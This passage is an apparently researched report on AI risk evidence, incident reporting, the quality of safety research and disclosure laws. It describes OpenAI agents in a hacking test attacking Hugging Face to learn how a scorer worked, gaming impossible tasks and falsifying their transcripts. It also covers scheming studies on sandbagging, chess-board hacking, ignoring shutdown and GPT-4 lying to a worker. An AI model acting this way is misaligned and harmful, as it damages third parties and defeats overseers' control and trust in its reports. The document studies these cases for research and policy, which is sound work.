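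Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the size of AI's lead in pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If AI's lead was 14.7 pence, AI was about eleven times as effective at the low end of that range, but only a little over twice as effective at the high end.

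The researchers also found that AI's advantage in changing opinions likely came from writing longer replies faster. AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the donation experiment received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In the political experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The first measurements accurately reflected what people did straight after a conversation but were a poor guide to lasting influence.

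The donation experiment came much closer to the real activity than the laboratory trial could, because the money was real and fundraisers do send text messages. But the participants had agreed to take part in paid research and stood to lose at most £1, so the result may not apply to a large donation or a vote.

### When people misjudge how much AI helps them

People can be badly wrong about whether AI helps them, though asking them is much cheaper than running a trial. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

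*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task to compare each developer's work with and without it. The developers' average forecast implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Their average estimate afterwards implied 80 minutes, but the measured figure was 119 minutes.

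Other settings gave different results. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 96 Google engineers. Those with AI spent about 21% less time on a complex task, though the confidence interval was wide. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other tools or later years.

The slowdown should now be treated as a finding about early 2025. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers from the original trial (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero change.

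METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than the study found. Randomisation cannot correct for people or tasks that never enter the trial. If the developers who gain most from AI avoid an experiment that may forbid them to use it, the results will understate how much AI helps.

Researchers have also tried to estimate the effect from company records. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate is more recent than the trials, but it has no comparison group and depends on how much a line of code is worth.

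### What incident records leave out

Trials of dangerous activities have to use harmless substitutes. Incident records avoid that problem because they describe real events, but nobody selects those events to be representative. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail, were well documented, but systematic data on how common and serious they were remained limited.

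An incident enters the records only if someone notices it, realises that AI was involved and reports it. Suppose there are 200 incidents in each of two years, and people report 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second. Recorded incidents would rise from 20 to 60, although the actual number stayed the same. This reporting bias can also hide a real increase. Victims may keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and companies with poor monitoring may fail to notice incidents.

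Even a company with good reason to watch its AI systems can miss an incident they cause. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach of its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

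A count of incidents is also of little use for estimating risk without a denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, out of roughly 1,200 that had used an unsanctioned message board. That is about 58% of the board's users. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. If the total was 30,000, only about 2.3% took part.

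Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because the agents had reduced safeguards and many of them had impossible tasks. They also shared information and gave one another assignments, so the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

The breach could also appear several times in a database. One researcher might count the single attack, another might count each organisation affected, and a third might collect news stories without noticing that they describe the same event. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and merge separate events. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said this incident was separate from others involving AISI and a company called Irregular.

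People who keep incident records can limit these errors by defining what counts as one incident, linking reports of the same event and keeping dated corrections. Legal duties to report serious incidents can reduce reporting bias, but calculating incident rates also requires developers to disclose how much they use and test their systems.

### Three accounts of one breach

Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account of the breach. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a third one jointly. The main events, as Forlini and the joint investigation describe them, were:

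| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activities leading up to the breach begin at OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents in a hacking test set up the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical account |
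| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face had records from the systems that the agents broke into, and OpenAI had records of its own test and response. Because the companies held separate evidence and both concluded that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, that conclusion is about as secure as a finding about an AI incident can be.

Hugging Face's records were less useful for explaining why the attack happened. Wijk and colleagues could examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning text. They found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the test answers, although early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for those answers. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Much of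 that effort went into evading a check that, as the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never put in place.

The test contributed to the problem. Its creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Faulty benchmark tasks can therefore encourage cheating as well as distort scores.

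OpenAI was in the best position to examine its own monitoring. It acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's admission is fairly credible because it goes against the company's interest. But the report leaves out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, which Forlini identifies as a gap.

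The joint investigation was more independent, but not completely. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also say they stand by those conclusions, although they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

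The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. To check how complete their data were, the investigators traced 100 random messages back to the agents that sent them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

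OpenAI drew on the joint investigation when it wrote its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report in advance or check its claims. Where the two accounts agree about the agents' reasoning, they rely largely on the same OpenAI data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between OpenAI and Hugging Face about the breach.

The cause of the behaviour is less certain than the sequence of events. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months. The joint investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

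It also did not assess whether the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI concluded that those safeguards would have identified the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think one set of them would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. For reassurance, the public therefore still relies mainly on OpenAI's own assessment.

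## How safety research is checked, funded and given priorities

Several organisations with separate records examined the Hugging Face breach, but most findings about AI safety come from a single team. Researchers in older fields, such as medicine, have developed practices for catching mistakes that a single team misses. AI safety researchers have adopted some of these, but seem to have been slowest to adopt independent verification, which means having a claim checked by people who neither made it nor gain from it.

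### How separate studies become a body of knowledge

Careful researchers preregister a study by publishing their main question and analysis plan before they collect data, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial. They also publish null results, where a study found no effect, and share their data and code so that others can rerun the analysis. Another team can then attempt a replication by repeating the study with new data.

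Suppose researchers test 100 new safeguards, of which only 10 work. Their studies detect a working safeguard 80% of the time and wrongly approve a useless one 5% of the time. If π is the share of safeguards that work, w the chance of detecting one that works and a the chance of a false alarm, then

share of reported successes that are false = a(1 − π) / (a(1 − π) + wπ)

In this example, the share of reported successes that are false is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.08), or 36%. The researchers would report about 12 successes, and four or five of them would be false. If other teams repeated each successful study with the same error rates, only about 3% of the safeguards that passed twice would be false successes, but one or two working safeguards would fail the second study.

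Publishing null results also matters. If the researchers reported only their 12 or so successes, readers would not know about the other 88 attempts and might conclude that most safeguards work.

A replication provides much less evidence if the second team repeats the first team's mistakes. For example, two teams that use the same faulty scoring program will probably get the same wrong result.

### Why safety claims need more checking than capability claims

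Customers will soon notice if a company exaggerates how well its model writes code, but an exaggerated claim about how well the model resists misuse may go unnoticed until a criminal gets past the safeguards.

Safety claims also concern the worst case more than the average. Suppose a shopping assistant and a system that helps run a power grid each handle a million requests. The shopping assistant makes 10,000 mistakes that cost £1 each, while the grid system makes one that costs £1 billion. The grid system has the better success rate (99.9999% compared with 99%) but does 100,000 times as much damage.

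Navaie treats this as separate from the difficulty of proving that a failure never happens, because a study can handle one well and the other badly. A team might attack its own model in every way it can think of, then publish only the attacks that failed. Another might report every failure but give only the average damage.

He adds that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing may be a sign of deception. This warning is reasonable, but if researchers treat both passed and failed tests as evidence of danger, no result could change their minds.

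### A proposed code of conduct

Navaie proposes a code of eight duties for safety researchers:

- preregister studies, and release code, data and models where it is safe to do so;
- report all results, including null results, and disclose conflicts of interest;
- match the strength of each claim to the evidence;
- get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim;
- keep data and models in a form that others can find and use later;
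- publish adversarial reviews alongside the main paper;
- keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain;
- separate speculation from fact.

The eighth duty is not settled. When Navaie turns the code into a scoring system, he replaces that duty with one to explain how officials should and should not use the result.

Only a few of these duties would apply to early, exploratory work, but all of them would apply to a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model. Researchers could keep dangerous material private by sharing it only with approved checkers or by delaying publication. A committee with named members would have to approve each restriction and set a date for reviewing it. Outsiders would test claims picked by lottery, to stop companies from avoiding checks by presenting their strongest claims as less important ones.

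A company that adopted the code alone would take on extra work that its competitors avoid. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require the code's practices, and funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. He accepts that the code might slow exploratory research and that the extra work could favour wealthy organisations. Nobody has yet tested whether the code makes research more reliable, so he calls it a proposal.

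### How often researchers follow these practices

To see how common such practices are, Navaie looked for five of them in ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend:

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Met the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Cited an independent check of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
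| Discussed remaining risks or limits | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

When none of n papers follows a practice, the upper end of this kind of interval is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96. For ten papers that gives 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. The interval therefore doesn't rule out that a quarter of alignment papers are independently verified, which would be fairly common, so it doesn't support Navaie's conclusion that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research.

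The study has other weaknesses. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, so nobody knows whether another reader would have coded them the same way. He also counted a check only if the paper itself cited it, which excludes replications done after publication, when other teams usually do them. Finding no checks is therefore good evidence that these researchers did not report an outside check before publishing, but weak evidence that nobody checked their claims later. Navaie is working on a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second, outside coder. If that study also found no independent checks, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

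The result for limitations is more encouraging, though the standard was low. A paper passed if it discussed its limitations substantively, even if it did not estimate the size of the remaining risk.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 against his code, giving 0 for an absent practice, 1 for a partial one and 2 for a full one. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of alignment research, so they are not a representative sample. Every group of papers averaged 1 for matching claims to evidence, 0 for full reporting and 0 for accounting for uncertainty.

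His own figures do not support his claim that independent verification scored near zero in every group. The average was 0 for papers on adversarial testing, 0.75 for papers on training models with human preferences, and 1 for each of the other two papers. Under his rules, a team could score 1 by thoroughly checking its own work, with no outside check. Independent checks may therefore still have been rare, but the scores do not measure this well.

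A second person scored three of the eight papers and agreed with Navaie on 83% of the scores. This agreement suggests that other people can use the scoring system, but it is little evidence of how alignment researchers in general behave.

### What chimpanzees can teach AI researchers

Some critics think the problem starts earlier, with how researchers design their experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

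A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Funders withdrew from the field after he published this negative result.

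Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Other studies use control groups that do not help answer the important question. In one experiment on "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), researchers told some models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and others to answer correctly. The first group did worse, but that may show only that models follow instructions.

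In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves.

One simple proposal for testing alarming claims about AI models is to repeat the experiment with a harmless subject. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction, people may take this as a sign that it wants to survive. Researchers could give another model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown result probably shows how models handle conflicting instructions, not a wish to survive.

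As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main scheming studies they discuss had been through formal peer review. They credit the field with high standards for sharing code and data, and say more researchers now use control conditions and some preregister parts of their analysis. They say they want better methods because the risk of scheming may be serious.

Researchers have offered two main defences of this kind of work. One is that a single example can show that a behaviour is possible. A team that observed a model hiding insider trading in a simulated company explicitly presented its result this way. That is a fair defence of a claim about what models can do, but it doesn't show how often they would do it.

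The other defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in frontier AI. This is a better argument for publishing before peer review than for leaving out a control group, because a team can often add one in much less than three months.

The Hugging Face breach has since weakened one of the objections raised by Summerfield and colleagues, that many experiments rely on contrived stories. In July 2026, agents attacked a real company without being instructed to. Many of those agents had been given impossible tasks, but the breach is still stronger evidence than a role-play that agents will take harmful actions nobody asked for.

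### When a safety score mostly measures ability

A company can also improve its score on a safety benchmark without doing anything specifically for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as safety research.

To look for this problem, they calculated an overall ability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They chose the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on safety benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation:

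ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both measures except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
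| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's views to please them | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score just by training a more capable model. The negative results may be more useful to a funder. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so that problem was unlikely to go away as models improved.

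A high correlation does not make a property unimportant. A model that knows more medicine will give safer advice, even if nobody trained it for safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

Ren and colleagues' method can also be unfair to experiments that compare a model with itself. They classify GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as mainly a test of ability because its scores have a correlation of 0.78 with ability. But researchers also use GPQA to study whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. If a new supervision technique helps people catch the same model's mistakes more often, the improvement does not come from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning for one measure of how well models judge their own certainty, which they say is misleading for comparing different models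 but may work for comparing techniques on a single model.

The models Ren and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. The check is still useful and takes little effort, and they recommend that the creators of every new safety benchmark report the result.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about what safety research is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many people in the field think and talk about their work. Ren and colleagues want a narrower definition, limited to goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability. A project to make a medical chatbot more accurate would count under the simple definition but probably not under the narrow one. A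 government that promises to spend more on AI safety therefore needs to say which definition it means.

### How money and access shape what researchers study

The field has unusually close social and financial ties. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) trace many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 it received a large sum from a fund linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt.

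The origin of an idea does not show whether it is true. A small group that began working on a neglected problem early was likely to be close-knit, but people who share funders, friends and assumptions may all miss the same mistake.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. If all of that counted as safety research, Navaie's proposed share for verification would be $10 million to $20 million. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

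A few funders can affect which topics become popular. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, attributes the recent surge of work on it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. He thinks the enthusiasm is misguided. Others in the field disagree, but whoever is right, researchers who need grants have a reason to work on the topics funders favour.

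Developers have influence over safety research because they control access to the most capable models. University researchers can't afford to train comparable models, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. According to the employee, researchers became reluctant to start projects they didn't expect to be approved. This is one person's anonymous account, but the problem is hard to detect from outside because a study that nobody starts produces no results to publish.

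Outside organisations are not fully separate from developers either. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and OpenAI supplied the data and free model access for METR's work on the breach. People who have worked at developers often understand the systems best, so excluding them would weaken the research.

Government institutes can reduce the dependence on private money. AISI employs its own scientists and funds outside research, including through its Alignment Project. AISI staff wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, which criticises work by several of the best-known organisations in the field. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and government institutes from different countries cooperate through an international network. However, Transformer reports that US federal funding agencies have little interest in alignment research. Public money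 also does not solve the access problem, because a government institute still needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model unless the law requires the developer to provide access.

Better technology could make that cooperation easier. Researchers are working on secure systems in which outside testers can't copy the model and the developer can't see which tests they run. Such systems would protect the developer's secrets and make it harder for the developer to train the model to pass particular tests.

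### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

With limited money, governments and companies also have to decide which research matters most. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an attempt to set shared priorities. It updates the 2025 edition using proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The draft went to a steering committee and to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and was then revised over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from American and Chinese AI companies, government institutes and universities.

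The agenda has four areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers how likely and how severe harms are.
- **Development** covers building systems that are safe before anyone uses them.
- **Control** covers monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong.
- **Societal resilience** covers preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse.

The 2025 edition had only the first three. The later edition added societal resilience because the growing number of incidents suggested that prevention would not be enough. For example, researchers could help owners of critical software fix weaknesses faster, or help suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

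The new edition also puts more stress on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It estimates that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and calls for better ways to stop users from removing safeguards. A third priority is testing models that can recognise when they are being tested or can resist oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

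The agreement of competing companies and countries on this list is valuable, but it is a limited guide to spending. The summary for policymakers covers seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking them or estimating costs, so an official with money for two projects would still have to choose between areas. The process may also have favoured topics on which competitors can comfortably cooperate. The agenda draws on the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio helped to lead both, so the two are not independent.

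The agenda suggests that more research may not be the main need in some areas. Existing methods, according to the agenda, could have prevented many recent incidents. It describes the science on sexual abuse images as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A rule or an industry standard might achieve more there than more research funding.

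### Who checks research done by AI

Frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. This could help a field that has too few people to check its own results, but it also gives people much more to check. The Singapore Consensus warns that human staff may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

The 3/n rule from the section on testing shows how much work checking could take. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 safety analyses a month, and human experts check 30 at random without finding a serious error. They can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 10%, which could still mean about 100 faulty analyses. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to check about 300 with the same result. At two hours each, that would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one full-time expert.

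This assumes that the experts recognise every error they see. Their managers could test this by planting known errors and counting how many the experts catch.

Using another AI system as the checker would be cheaper, but two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach faced a version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which that model had taken part. A model from a different developer would be more independent, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

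Automation may also help capability research more than safety research. An AI system trying to make code run faster can measure its own success thousands of times a day. One trying to show that a model will never help a terrorist has no such measure, so people have to judge whether its argument is sound. Unless more people can do this, AI could produce safety claims much faster than anyone can verify them.

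## Rules that make AI developers disclose evidence

Frontier developers hold the models, the records of how people use them and the results of internal tests. Governments and outside researchers mostly see what the companies choose to release. Several governments now require some disclosure. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

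Much of the reasoning behind California's law comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the state's governor requested in 2024. In it, Bommasani and colleagues look at how other industries handled bad news. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain or speculative. It took lawsuits to reveal what tobacco companies knew about their products.

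These cases are a warning, but they do not show that AI developers behave the same way. OpenAI, for example, admitted in its report on the Hugging Face breach that it could have responded faster. Even so, outsiders know little about the risks and effects of developers' models. A 2024 index gave 14 major developers average transparency scores of 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

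Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers explain how they manage risks, because they know the technology best, and independent people check their explanations. The information should often go to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

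A safety framework is a company's account of how it tests for serious risks and what it will do about them. A system card is a report on one model, usually covering its abilities, test results and limits. Leading developers published both voluntarily before the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, required similar disclosures.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must disclose:

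| What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
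| Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing certain things, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The law will therefore produce little evidence about everyday harms such as scams or bad medical advice. Developers also don't have to disclose how many people use a model, so researchers will still struggle to calculate incident rates.

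According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but does not have to reach any given level of safety. It must follow its own framework, which is easier if the framework commits it to little, and must not make materially false statements about these risks. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, but no official has to approve a framework before the company releases a model.

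*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of policy researchers, also calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California will need to strengthen it. Some of that report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI or to the state office that receives the disclosures. Their moves don't make the analysis wrong, but they show how few people work on these rules, whether in government or at the companies that must follow them.

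The two thresholds largely address critics' concern that this kind of paperwork will burden small firms, and much of the information already exists inside the companies. However, the thresholds could also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the text of SB 53 and said that it might need to pass further laws.

Companies also have secrets to protect, and some test results could help an attacker. SB 53 lets a developer black out text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the full and published versions, but until then readers depend on the company's judgement. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by publishing what its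 competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive material to the government alone.

### What New York and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it has the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and similar duties to publish frameworks and model reports. Large developers must also register with the state.

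New York plans to do more of its own checking of AI developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help a state office review the frameworks that companies submit. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If it can attract enough specialists, officials will have a source of technical advice that does not depend on the developers.

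The EU AI Act covers more models. It requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model on the EU market, and it imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act also lets the European Commission demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

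The EU Act allows much larger fines than New York does. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million under the EU Act and $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue, in New York. A New York fine would hardly affect that company's budget, though it might still hurt its reputation.

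### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains why a developer thinks a model is safe enough to release, which test results do not, and engineers can challenge each step of the argument separately.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will almost never give advice on making weapons. A filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and a separate monitoring system would stop 90% on its own. If the two systems fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that succeed is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. But if every request that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the share is 1 in 100.

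A short summary could give the first figure and leave out the assumption behind it, that the two systems fail independently. A good safety case would state that assumption and give evidence for it, and a reviewer could then ask testers to look for requests that get past both systems. Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency about safety cases because these show how a developer justifies its decisions. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a company can comply without publishing a full argument.

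The developer that writes a safety case also wants to release its product, so it may leave out inconvenient evidence. A reviewer who knows less than the developer may not notice.

### Incident reports

Designers of a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must send it and who may see it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of events, because officials who receive too many trivial reports may miss the serious ones. They would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. SB 53 follows this advice fairly closely, and it also lets members of the public send reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

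The law's definition of a critical safety incident may be too narrow. Most types involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and published accounts of the Hugging Face breach describe none of these. The remaining type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. Some agents in the breach falsified parts of their transcripts, so the breach might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that it did not.

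Ziosi argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials seem to have noticed the gap. In November 2026 a state report, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended wider incident reporting, but this is not yet law.

Reporting deadlines also control only part of the delay, because the developer must first detect the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours in most cases. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July. If the breach had counted under both laws and both deadlines had run from that day, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California, 12 days later. The attack had ended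 on 13 July, so better monitoring could have moved both dates forward by a week.

The public will learn less than officials. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the report will not identify the AI models, as Johnson (2025) notes in the news site CalMatters. Leaving out their names may encourage companies to be frank, but it will also make it hard for researchers to tell whether an entry describes an event they already know about.

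Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how they used the agreement were unclear. This sharing could help a company fix a weakness quickly, but the government gets no evidence from it unless someone passes the information on.

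Collecting reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a US agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to handle compulsory reports of cyber incidents, though they think the benefits would probably be far greater. Under a narrow definition, AI reports should be much rarer than cyber reports, so California's costs should be lower, but someone with technical knowledge still has to read them.

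### Audits and evaluators inside companies

When nobody checks what companies disclose, they can publish a lot and change little, which critics call "transparency washing". The main answer is outside audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compares AI auditors with financial accounting firms. AI audits may share a weakness of financial audits, which is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

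Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that California passed in September 2026 to create a profession of AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests that would be expected to impair their objectivity, and each report must describe the audit's limitations. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade for auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

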